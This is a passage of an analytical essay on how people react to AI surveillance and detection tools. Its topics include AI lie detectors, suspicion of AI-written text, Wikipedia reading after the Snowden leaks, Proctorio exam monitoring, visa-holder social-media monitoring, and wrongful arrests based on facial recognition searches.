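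People using the better AI detected lies less well than the AI did alone. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a judge rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The better AI scored 0.90 alone, and people using it scored 0.76. People using the weaker AI scored 0.57 and that AI alone scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

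*Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026), a news report on the study, attributes the result to people's reluctance to accuse others of lying. That is one of two explanations that Loconte and colleagues offer, and they measured only the other, overconfidence. People who thought they were better than the AI departed further from its verdicts, and even participants who knew it was 89% accurate rated themselves, on average, as slightly better. If overconfidence explains the result, the harm is type (C), since the judges believed too little in a tool that worked.

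The participants also had little reason to get the answer right, since they received no bonus for accuracy and the accused faced no consequences. About a quarter of the people recruited failed attention or other checks. When the researchers included them in the analysis, the finer interaction between accuracy, confidence and type of verdict disappeared.

### Whether operators are credulous

The two lie-detection experiments conflict less than they seem to. Loconte and colleagues showed everyone the AI's verdict, as von Schenk and colleagues did with their forced group, and in both cases people resisted accusations. The people who followed the verdict had asked for it and paid for it. The credulous operators in these studies were therefore a minority who chose the tool because they thought it was good.

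Most judges were sceptical and did not buy the tool's verdict, but this did not protect the honest authors whose judges did buy it. On the figures above, these authors had roughly a 43% chance of being called liars, compared with 23% for honest authors whose judges had no tool.

How far these results apply to real work depends on who uses the tool and why. A detective who chooses to run a search resembles the buyers, and a recruiter whose employer installs a scoring system resembles the forced group. But professionals make the same kind of judgment hundreds of times, under time pressure, and a manager may ask why they ignored the software. A volunteer who judges one stranger for 50p has none of those reasons to follow the software. The experiments can show which conditions increase reliance, but not how common overreliance is in police stations or personnel departments.

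### Judging people for having used an AI

People also judge others for seeming to have used AI. Kadoma and colleagues' experiments on "perceptual harms" used 16 press releases, all written by people. The researchers edited half of them by hand to sound more like AI, for example by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers". Each participant judged four fictional freelancers, two from each of the groups under comparison, and any firm suspicion of AI use was mistaken because no text came from an AI.

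| Experiment | Participants | Share suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42%, women 35% |
| Race | 334 | White men 40%, Black men 37% (could be chance) |
| Nationality | 272 | East Asian men 42%, white American men 35% (not clear after allowing for writing style) |

People misjudged human writing in roughly four cases out of ten. They often disagreed about the clues, with some treating grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI and others as a sign of a human author.

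Participants also rated how likely they were to hire each freelancer, from 0 to 100. Freelancers they thought had written the text themselves got around 70 to 80, and those they strongly suspected of using AI got about 40. If suspicion caused all of this drop, the men in the gender experiment lost only two or three points on average by attracting more suspicion than the women, less than a tenth of what a strongly suspected individual lost.

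The edited texts don't show how much of the drop came from readers who suspected AI because they already disliked the writing, since "affable villagers" is also worse prose. In some comparisons, edited texts got lower ratings even from equally suspicious readers. Better evidence comes from earlier research, cited by Kadoma and colleagues, in which people trusted an email less after learning that AI had helped write it. Participants in the press-release experiments knew they were looking for AI and weren't really hiring anybody, so a client who never thinks about AI would probably be less harsh.

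This type (C) harm depends on what readers think AI can do and on whether they think somebody used it. Participants in Kadoma and colleagues' study associated AI with poor writing. If readers came to think that AI writes better than most freelancers, they might think more highly of a text they suspected was AI-written, but the writer might still lose the job because the client could use the AI directly. Kadoma and colleagues expect the penalty to change as AI becomes normal at work, and suggest that writers may one day be judged badly for avoiding AI.

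## Web reading after Snowden and cheating in monitored exams

Websites and universities record what people do outside experiments, but nobody randomly assigns those people to feel watched, so a change in their behaviour may have another cause.

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described secret programmes such as PRISM, through which the NSA obtained data from nine internet companies, including Google and Microsoft. These programmes were already running, so the leaks changed what the public believed about surveillance much more than what the NSA could do. If people's web reading changed that month, this change in belief is a plausible cause.

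### How an interrupted time series works

An interrupted time series compares the trend in a regular count before an event with the trend after it. Suppose a town library lends 100, 102, 104 and 106 chemistry books in four successive months. The police then announce that they will inspect lending records, and over the next four months the library lends 85, 84, 83 and 82. If the old trend had continued, it would have lent 108 in the fifth month. The announcement therefore seems to have cost 23 loans at once and turned a rise of 2 a month into a fall of 1. Researchers estimate these numbers by fitting

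$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t,$$

where $Y_t$ is the count in month $t$ (starting at 0), $D_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and $P_t$ is the number of months since the first month after it. In the library, $\beta_1$ is 2, the sudden change $\beta_2$ is −23, and the change in slope $\beta_3$ is −3.

Comparing averages before and after the announcement can mislead. If the library had lent 106, 104, 102 and 100 books before it and 98, 96, 94 and 92 after it, the average would have dropped from 103 to 95, although lending had kept falling at the same rate and the announcement had changed nothing. Fitting lines avoids that mistake, but the estimated effect of the police announcement still includes the effect of anything else that happened that month, such as the start of the school holidays. A researcher can partly guard against this by running the same analysis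 on cookery books, which the announcement should not affect.

### The fall in Wikipedia reading

Penney applied this method to Wikipedia in a 2016 article. He took the keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security lists under "terrorism" for monitoring social media, and found 48 matching articles in the English Wikipedia, including "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". Readers opened them 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

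He also asked 415 people recruited online how sensitive the topics were. When asked how likely they were to avoid a topic if they knew that the government was monitoring people online, they gave an average of 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That is below the midpoint, so they expected a weak effect at most.

Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell 19%, from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards. The fitted lines show an immediate drop of 34%, after which views kept rising. But the article on Hamas distorted these figures. It drew about 72,000 views in an ordinary month, but 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting. Without that article, the immediate drop was 24%, and a gain of 41,000 views a month turned into a loss of 26,000. Penney's evidence of a lasting chill therefore depends on leaving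 out one article. He had a good reason to leave it out, but its effect on the results shows how strongly news affects these counts.

He ran the same analysis on articles that should not worry anybody.

| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | Down 24% | Rising before, falling after |
| 30 most sensitive of these | Down 26% | Rising before, falling after |
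| Domestic security agencies | Down 19% (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | Down 2% (could be chance) | Falling before and after |
| 26 most popular, such as "Game of Thrones" | Down, but could be chance | No clear change |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down 15% | Still rising |

Since Wikipedia's overall traffic fell 15%, Penney attributes roughly 10 percentage points of the fall in terrorism articles to the leaks. The contrast with the security agency articles is unclear because their 19% fall could be chance or a real effect. When Penney corrected for each month tending to resemble the one before, the falls were 25% for the sensitive terrorism articles and 7% for the security agency articles. The size of the gap therefore depends on the statistical model.

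### The objections and the replies

The study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had brought against the NSA. Penney was the foundation's unpaid expert, and the US Department of Justice asked the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond.

Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected mainly to the timing. Views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the first leak. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that views fell only 9% from April to May, but 27% from May to July. He also compared models that put the break in March, April, May or June, and reported that June fitted best in 46 of 48 tests. Salzberg replied that many of these tests were duplicates, since the total and the average of the same articles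 give the same result, and that none included other causes, such as news or the season.

The Boston bombing is a serious problem for the study. The four articles that people rated most sensitive were "improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate", which people also look up after a bombing. "Ammonium nitrate" drew 138,000 views in April 2013, compared with an average of 49,000 in the months on either side. Penney offers the sharp fall in views of the most sensitive articles as support for a chilling effect, but fading interest in the bombing would produce a similar pattern.

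Summer also makes the data harder to interpret. A Wikimedia witness acknowledged that readership dips when schools close, and Penney's data include only one earlier summer for comparison. Penney rightly argued that readers have no reason to prefer reading about terrorism in spring, but students also read about it for their courses.

Penney's data also left out readers on phones, a gap noted in The Signpost's otherwise admiring review, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017). Salzberg calculated that mobile devices' share of English Wikipedia views grew from about 12% to 32% during the study. If total reading had stayed level, that shift alone would have cut desktop views by 23%, which could explain much of the gradual decline after June but not a sudden drop in one month. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all devices, so they don't correct for this.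 When Salzberg roughly adjusted for phones and extended the data to 2018, views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their 2012 to 2014 level.

The two experts also disagreed about the choice of articles. Salzberg argued that a list from 2011 becomes outdated, because interest in old topics wanes and the list omits newer ones, such as Islamic State. Penney replied that nobody has a complete list of sensitive articles and that choosing them by hand would have invited bias. That is a good reason to use the government's list, but it doesn't solve the problem Salzberg described.

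When Salzberg analysed each article's views separately, the drop in June was no longer statistically significant. But his calculation treated the permanent difference in popularity between articles such as "Pakistan" and "dirty bomb" as random noise, which makes any change hard to detect. He acknowledged that this model was also incorrect.

The sudden fall in mid-2013 is real, and surveillance may explain part of it, but nobody can say how much. The evidence for a lasting decline is weak. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* calls the study "clear and compelling" evidence that tens of millions of people were chilled, but this overstates the data, which count page views rather than people. The Supreme Court ended the lawsuit in February 2023 by declining to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

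### Google searches and other traces

Penney adapted his design from a study of Google searches by Alex Marthews, of the non-profit Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker of MIT. According to its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, the study covered 282 search terms in eleven countries, and independent raters had scored the terms for sensitivity. Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after June 2013. One report said Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a wild exaggeration of a small change.

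According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as "escorts", though users abroad did. If a general worry about privacy had caused the fall in other searches, Americans would probably have avoided these terms too, so they seem to have been worried about the government.

This study also has weaknesses. Google publishes relative scores from 0 to 100 instead of raw counts, the data end in 2013, and some users may have moved to search engines that the leaks did not mention. Accounts of the finding differ. StatsChat describes a fall in the US but not in other countries, while the abstract reports one across countries. Salzberg notes that a 2017 version of the paper, which adjusts for more variables, seems to find a smaller fall that is not statistically significant.

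Other research from the same years is also inconsistent. Sören Preibusch examined searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. He found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the leaks, but the change "faded quickly". In a 2013 experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that people behaved differently when embarrassing facts about them might appear online, though the participants had partly chosen that risk. Together, these studies suggest that the reaction to the leaks was modest and brief.

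### What readers knew

In June 2013, news outlets reported that the NSA collected internet traffic on a huge scale, but readers could not find out whether it recorded who had opened an encyclopedia article, or what it would do with that information. They had some reason to be afraid, since one leaked slide listed Wikipedia among the websites of interest.

Salzberg complained that the study could not tie the fall to a particular programme or to how that programme really operated. This was a serious objection in the lawsuit, because the foundation was challenging one programme, Upstream. It matters less for perceived capability, because readers could react only to what they had heard. But nobody asked readers what they believed, so the counts can't show whether people overestimated the NSA or judged it correctly. The counts also can't separate beliefs about what the agency could see from fears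 of what it might do to an innocent reader.

### An exam monitor that caught nobody

Exam monitoring is easier to study because researchers can test what the software detects. When universities closed their buildings during the COVID-19 pandemic, many began using programs that watch students through their own computers. Proctorio, one of the best known, uses the webcam, microphone and keyboard to give each student's behaviour a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Staff can then review the recording.

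In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues tested the software at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They paid 30 computer science students to sit a mock exam. They told six to cheat, asked five to act nervously, and left 19 to behave normally. Six staff members reviewed the recordings without knowing the students' roles.

The software flagged none of the 30 students, six of whom were cheating. The staff caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student. Their check wasn't fully independent of the software, because they found whole recordings so dull that they skipped to the moments it had marked. Even after adjusting the software's settings with knowledge of who had cheated, the researchers could not get three of the six into the most suspicious fifth of the class.

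Six cheats are too few to establish Bergmans and colleagues' conclusion that the detection rate is near zero. Software that catches 39% of cheats would miss all six about one time in 20. The cheats were also unusually skilled, could compare ideas with each other, and risked nothing if the software caught them, so ordinary students might be easier to catch. But the honest volunteers had little reason to be anxious, so a real exam might produce more false positives.

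Bergmans and colleagues compare the software to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. Their evidence that it helps is a survey in which most of the 30 students said that monitoring would prevent cheating, but this is an opinion about other people's behaviour. The experiment could not measure deterrence because the researchers decided who would cheat. The comparison also slightly understates what the software can do. Bergmans and colleagues think that it would easily expose crude cheating, such as two students sitting together and conferring, and that this is why students don't try it.

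### Marks with and without monitoring

Better evidence on deterrence comes from studies, summarised by Bergmans and colleagues, that compare the marks of monitored and unmonitored students.

| Setting | Difference in marks |
|---|---|
| Online course in medical terminology, 147 students | Unmonitored students scored 14% higher and took twice as long |
| Test of cognitive ability, 295 people | Unmonitored people scored higher; 19% of them withdrew, against 30% of those monitored |
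| Two online courses, before and after monitoring began in 2018 | Marks fell by 10% to 20% |
| Economics course taught in person, with a human invigilator | Unmonitored students scored 11%, 11% and 15% higher in three exams |
| The same course taught online, with a monitoring service | Unmonitored students scored 5% higher in the first exam and 0.8% higher in the second |

The consistent direction of the results suggests that monitoring stops some cheating, but none of these studies observed cheating. Monitoring could also lower marks by making honest students nervous, an explanation preferred by another team, which found a gap of only 3%. The comparison before and after 2018 resembles an interrupted time series and has the same weakness, because the effect of anything else that changed in 2018 would look like an effect of monitoring. In the test of cognitive ability, the higher withdrawal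 rate means the two groups may have differed by the end.

These studies also can't show whether students were reacting to the belief that the software could catch them or to real detection. To find out, a university would have to compare working software with a sham that shows the same warnings but records nothing, and none of these researchers did that. Bergmans and colleagues name two products in connection with these results, both competitors of Proctorio.

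Proctorio has publicly defended its product, though not in response to the Twente test. Vice's *Students Are Easily Cheating 'State-of-the-Art' Test Proctoring Tech* cites ten students who said they had cheated under Proctorio without being detected. The company told Vice that its combination of methods was the best protection then available, and that privacy rules usually prevented universities from using a more sophisticated version. Neither the company's statements nor the accounts of ten students who volunteered to talk about cheating provide a detection rate.

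### Whether a useful bluff is worth keeping

A university could accept that the software catches almost nobody and still want it. If students believe it works, fewer will cheat, and honest students will no longer compete against marks gained by cheating. The argument is reasonable for casual cheating. The monitored students' lower marks are consistent with it, and during the pandemic some universities had no better option ready.

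But the bluff harms honest students. A company records their faces and rooms, however little the software detects. In the Twente survey, students worried about who would see the data and how long the university would keep it. Other surveys also find anxiety among monitored students.

Honest students may also come under suspicion. Eindhoven University of Technology recommends that staff review the most suspicious 20% of recordings. If 720 students, the size of Twente's bachelor programme in computer science, sat an exam and 36 of them cheated, staff would review 144 recordings. Even if the software ranked all 36 cheats at the top, the other 108 recordings would belong to honest students. Raising the software's sensitivity doesn't solve the problem. A student in Munich who asked to see his own recording told Vice that when a staff member raised the sensitivity, the screen became a "sea of red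 flags", all of them false.

The bluff probably stops working sooner in exams than in the expenses software example, because students take exams every term and can tell their classmates when they cheat without being caught. In the online economics course, the gap between monitored and unmonitored marks shrank from 5% to 0.8% by the second exam. Students who had been too afraid to cheat may have lost their fear, or honest students may have got used to the camera, and two exams are too few to tell. A few students told Vice that being forced to use the software made them more likely to cheat, as an act of rebellion.

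As fewer students believe that the software can catch cheating, those who still obey it will compete against others who cheat. The university may also trust marks that it would otherwise have checked. It could verify some results in other ways, such as short oral exams, but its staff would then know that the software rarely detects anything. As with the polygraph, they would struggle to keep that from the people the software is meant to deter.

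Bergmans and colleagues suggest having a person watch a small group of students live, without recording them. They expect this to deter casual cheating just as well and to miss the same skilled cheats, though they did not test it. It also would not require anyone to believe in a detector that doesn't work.

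## Surveys and interviews with people under watch

Page counts don't show what Wikipedia's readers believed about the NSA or why some of them stayed away. To learn that, researchers have to ask people who know or suspect that they are under surveillance. Their answers include reasons and private decisions that servers don't record, but the findings depend on who replies and how well they can explain their own behaviour.

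### Visa holders and their social media

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department had begun an initiative called "Catch and Revoke". Officials would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That October, three trade unions sued: the United Auto Workers, which also represents about 120,000 university workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers. They allege that the government searches foreigners' posts for opinions it dislikes, including criticism of Israel and of the Trump administration. A State Department spokesman replied in The Intercept's *Unions Sue to Stop AI Surveillance* (2025) that the country has no obligation to let in foreigners who "commit acts of anti-American, pro-terrorist, and antisemitic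 hate".

The public doesn't know which tools the agencies use or how often they are right. Secretary of State Marco Rubio declined to describe the process in March 2025 because, he said, "we're looking for more people". At Twente, researchers could check the exam software because they knew who had cheated. Outsiders can't check Catch and Revoke this way, and it isn't clear what would count as a mistake. For example, the government's report on Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown University researcher whom immigration agents later arrested, concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content", which may well have been correct.

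The public evidence on the best-known cases involves people more than software. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented university professors in a related lawsuit, has published testimony by Peter Hatch, an official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). He said his analysts had orders to look into people named on Canary Mission, a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists. They compiled dossiers on those for whom they found relevant material. The work was too much for a normal unit, so ICE set up a special team. Software may have helped the analysts, and other parts of the programme may rely on it much more, but this testimony doesn't describe software that found the activists by reading everybody's posts.

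Officials encouraged the belief that the government was watching everybody. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles work permits and green cards, announced in April 2025 that "EVERYONE should be on notice". In November it reported that it had completed 12,502 individual social media checks that fiscal year. This figure excludes checks by the State Department and ICE, but it is tiny next to the 55 million people who hold US visas.

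In U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the government's lawyers dispute that the programme covers all visa holders and argue that it is not reasonable for "everyone" to feel threatened by such announcements. A judge let the lawsuit go ahead in October 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. The lawyers may be right about who is under surveillance, in which case many people have changed their behaviour because of a capability that the government advertised and now says it isn't using on them.

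### What the unions found

UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) reports the results of each union's survey of its own members. Members who hadn't heard of the monitoring before the survey got no further questions. The others said whether they had changed their social media activity because of it. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the people who identified themselves as non-citizens.

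| Union | Aware of the monitoring | Changed their activity | Non-citizens who changed | Everyone else who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) | 254 of 513 (50%) |
| CWA | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 37 of 117 (32%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) | 289 of 954 (30%) |

The UAW's overall figure is higher partly because a larger share of its respondents were non-citizens. With the AFT's mix of citizens and non-citizens, the UAW's figure would be 51% instead of 61%. Many of the other respondents were protecting someone else. Of the 453 UAW members who acted out of fear for themselves or people they knew, 275 were worried about international students in their lives.

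These percentages describe a small and probably unusual group. Slightly more than 1,000 UAW members answered, out of nearly a million active and retired, and the unions' account of the survey doesn't include a response rate or how they recruited people. The percentages are also higher because they leave out people who were unaware. If those people are counted as having changed nothing, the AFT's 33% becomes 20% and the CWA's becomes 18%.

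The more serious worry is that frightened members were more likely to reply. If people who had changed their activity were five times as likely to fill in the survey as people who hadn't, the 217 UAW non-citizens who changed would count for about 43, against 40 who didn't, and the true share would be about 52%. The same correction would lower the share among all UAW members who knew of the monitoring from 61% to 24%. So the headline figure could easily be far too high, but the share among UAW non-citizens would fall below half only if the bias were extreme. The CWA had only nine non-citizens, too few to draw any conclusion from.

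The unions also had an interest in the results, because they need to show that the programme harms their members. Their lawyers at the digital rights group EFF included some of the results, rounded, in the press release announcing the lawsuit. The unions did report some results that don't help them, including that some members, especially citizens, said the monitoring had made them more active in the union.

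The survey is also limited as evidence about perceived capability. It described the programme as government monitoring of social media for certain kinds of speech, without mentioning AI. The unions don't report asking members how much they thought the government could see, or how accurately. The survey therefore measures a reaction to surveillance in general, and some respondents may have pictured an official reading posts on Instagram.

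### What members thought the government could see

The unions' accounts of individual members are more informative about belief. One UAW member on a student visa, who had read about the AI in the news, deleted posts about Palestine from a private Twitter account that didn't carry the member's real name. Deleting them makes sense only if the government might be able to see the private posts and identify who wrote them. The fear has some basis, since some visa applicants have to make their profiles public and people who apply for immigration benefits may have to list every account they have used in the past five years.

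Others were responding to what had happened to people like them. A CWA member with permanent residence stopped posting political commentary after the arrest of Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University. Officials had cited an opinion piece she co-wrote for the student newspaper, although according to a State Department memo they had no evidence of antisemitic activity. An immigration judge later found no legal grounds to deport her. Under deterrence theory, a penalty that large is enough to silence people even when the chance of detection is tiny, so members didn't need to believe the AI system was very capable.

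The fear in these accounts is mostly of being identified correctly. The members did support the Palestinians or criticise the administration, and a better detector would only find them faster. This is type (A) harm. One CWA member instead feared being falsely labelled a "terrorist", but expected the label to come from how officials classify Palestinian advocacy, which more accurate software wouldn't change.

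Much of what people gave up would not appear in web traffic. The CWA member with permanent residence also dropped Palestine from the courses they taught and deleted an X account that had been useful for their career. A UAW member hurt their career by staying in the United States for fear of not getting a new visa to return. According to EFF, one union member decided not to report wage theft. Posting data would show the deleted account but not the reason for it, and would not show the decision about wage theft.

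Some reactions to being watched would look like the opposite of a chill to anyone counting public accounts. In the UAW survey, 27 people had made a private account public, 22 of them because they expected trouble from the government otherwise. But 26 of the 27 had also limited what they said or who could see it, so an analyst reading their pages would see an edited version of them.

The unions naturally chose to describe members whom the programme had affected, so their stories show what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

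### Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 44 people, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*. They were opposition politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and leaders of civil society groups, and all had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Interviewees in Zimbabwe spoke of forced disappearance as a reality, and a Ugandan described asking before each post whether it was worth going back to prison for.

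Interviewees in both countries censored themselves, avoided people whom the state might be watching, and lost trust in their colleagues. A Ugandan who used to criticise the government bluntly on television now has "to talk in parables", partly because station owners, who were also afraid, persuaded him to tone it down. A Zimbabwean with a well-known Twitter account estimated that about a third of the account's tweets came from other people, some of them in government, who were too scared to post the information themselves. Someone counting tweets would attribute them all to one outspoken person and miss the silence of the others.

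Uncertainty caused much of the harm. Activists suspected that some of their friends were informers but couldn't be sure. One Zimbabwean activist began to leave drinks with friends without saying goodbye, because of a constant feeling of being watched. *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, a companion paper on Zimbabwe by Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, takes its title from this activist's words. The activist's group gave up large demonstrations and held small ones with people they trusted. In Uganda, an interviewee said that people can't organise by phone because they "perceive that infrastructure to be infiltrated". That perception deters them whether or not the state really listens to their calls.

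Murray and colleagues were trying to get around a problem that the legal scholar Daniel Solove had described. A court can't simply accept a person's word that surveillance silenced her, because then anybody could claim it, but nobody can prove what she would have said without surveillance. Murray and colleagues therefore look for a pattern across many people, and the accounts from the two countries are very similar.

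The pattern makes it unlikely that individuals invented their stories. It is weaker evidence about what caused the changes they described, because activists share stories with each other, and the researchers chose people who already felt watched and then asked how they had changed. Murray and colleagues included nobody from the same circles who felt unwatched. The selection could also understate the harm, because everyone they interviewed was still doing work that challenged the government, so the study missed people who had given up entirely. One interviewee described meeting such a person, a woman shaken to find that someone was following her and monitoring her posts.

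The interviews also can't isolate the effect of AI, or of any other technology. The surveillance combined informers, physical tailing and digital monitoring, and Murray and colleagues consider it untenable to separate them. They argue that the findings still apply to large-scale digital surveillance because the chill comes from fear of being observed, by whatever means. That is plausible for self-censorship, and the American survey fits it, but it is less convincing for the loss of trust. Activists who fear informers have reason to suspect their friends, whereas a program that reads public posts mainly gives them reason to post less. Some UAW members have stopped joining union group chats, though, so the two fears may overlap in practice.

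### A reminder of surveillance, assigned at random

All of these people knew they were answering questions about surveillance, and they had their own reasons to feel watched. An experiment can avoid both problems by reminding only some participants, chosen at random, that the government may be monitoring them.

In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State in Iraq and asked how willing they would be to voice their opinion on it. She was testing an older idea called the spiral of silence, in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view seem even rarer and silences more of those who hold it.

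The result depended on what people thought of surveillance. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, those who supported it spoke up more when they believed that most people agreed with them, and less when they believed that most didn't. Those who merely tolerated it did the same to a lesser degree. The two groups made up most of the participants. So the people who conformed had no great objection to being monitored, and would probably not have joined a lawsuit about it.

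This looks like support for Penney's theory that watched people follow the crowd, but deterrence theory can explain it too. The post was about American military action, so people who felt outnumbered may mostly have been critics of the strikes, with more reason to worry about what the government would think of them. Repeating the study with a topic on which the government has no position would separate the two explanations. The study also measured willingness to comment on an invented post, so participants risked nothing. Dividing 255 people by reminder, attitude to surveillance and how popular they think their view is leaves few in each group. A pattern that appears only in some subgroups needs a larger repeat before anybody relies on it.

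### Workers whose employers read their feelings

Two studies of emotion AI at work, by Corvite and colleagues and by Roemmich and colleagues, are less direct evidence of behaviour than the union survey, because most participants were imagining the technology. Even so, both teams conclude that fixing its errors and biases would not remove all of the harm. Roemmich and colleagues therefore argue for a right to "emotional privacy", which an employer could violate even if its readings were perfectly accurate.

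The evidence from visa holders makes this argument more credible, because they report having already deleted, withdrawn or stayed at home to keep the government from learning something true. But a visa holder who is read correctly can lose the right to live in the country, while an office worker might get a concerned email from her manager or lose a promotion, and may not know which to expect. Workers who expect the email could mask much less than those who expect to lose the promotion, even under the same software.

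Hypothetical questions handle this badly because each respondent has to guess the employer's intentions. Someone who distrusts her boss imagines the worst use of the data, so her answer about emotion AI partly reflects her view of her boss. An interviewer can at least ask her what she is imagining. Interviews can also reach people who have no public behaviour to count, such as the disabled worker who expected to keep masking while alone in her office. If she did, her work records would not show it, and the detector would classify her as fine.

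## Police and prosecutors who trusted a tool

When a detective overrates an AI, the mistake harms someone else, who may not know the software exists until they are in jail. Reports of wrongful arrests describe how this happens in more detail than any experiment. Much of that detail comes from lawsuits and defence lawyers, and the police dispute some of it.

### What a face search returns

A face search begins with a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a bank's security camera. The software turns the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers for every photo on file. It then returns the closest photos, either a fixed number of them or all those above a similarity threshold. They show the people on file who look most like the culprit, but the culprit may not be on file.

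Suppose the police search a million photos with software that wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000. That error rate would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which takes a single comparison, but a million comparisons produce about ten innocent candidates. Suppose also that the culprit has an even chance of being on file, and that the software finds him 95% of the time if he is. The average list then contains ten innocent people and 0.475 culprits, so the chance that a given candidate is the culprit is

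$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 4.5\%,$$

or less than one in twenty. The first candidate on the list is a better bet than the tenth, but in more than half of these searches the list contains only innocent people.

Detectives often check a candidate by comparing the two pictures themselves. This helps less than they might expect, because the software has already picked people who look like the culprit. If a detective accepts 90% of culprits and half of the look-alikes, a candidate who passes her check is the culprit only about 8% of the time. If she instead checks whether the candidate was near the crime scene that day, and the photos come from all over the country, perhaps one innocent candidate in 100 would pass. A candidate who passes that check is the culprit about 83% of the time.

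### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo on the card through face search software, which returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, who had never been to North Dakota. This account comes from Lipps's federal complaint, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

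West Fargo's police chief later described the result as a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). His department passed it to Fargo police, where a detective compared the bank's surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photo and made her a suspect. According to the complaint, she and the woman in the video had different builds, facial features and tattoos.

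The software came from Clearview AI, whose database covers 3 billion people, according to the Mozilla Foundation. At the error rate in the example above, one search of that many photos would match 30,000 innocent people. Clearview requires police agencies to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive" and that officers must do more research, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. The complaint alleges that Fargo police nevertheless presented the match as a positive identification, as WFMD's *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026) reports.

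*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) reproduces the police department's timeline. Fargo police sent the case to the county's prosecutors on 2 June. On 1 July the prosecutors issued charges, and a judge signed a warrant and authorised extradition. Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July, at gunpoint by her account, while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and arrived at the jail in Fargo on 30 October. A court set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay.

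The police say the detective didn't learn she was there until 5 December. He interviewed her on 19 December, more than five months after her arrest. By then her lawyer had bank records that showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 23 December. She left jail on Christmas Eve, having lost her home and car.

The face search may not explain all of her time in jail. Fargo's assistant police chief said in FOX 35 Orlando's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* that Tennessee had arrested her for a probation violation, and that it was unclear whether she stayed in jail there for that or because the extradition was slow. The complaint also mentions alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter.

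In March 2026, Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, defended the arrest by saying that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause. He also acknowledged "investigative errors" and said that the police should not have used the face search, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error* quotes him as saying of West Fargo's software that "we don't know how it's run or how it's overseen". His department had no policy on face searches because it didn't operate the software, but it adopted one on 25 March and stopped relying on West Fargo's results. The city denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her suit.

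### Kimberlee Williams

In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. The bank's investigator sent a picture of the culprit to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. A recipient ran a face search and replied with the name and photo of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group that represents Williams, published this account in April 2026.

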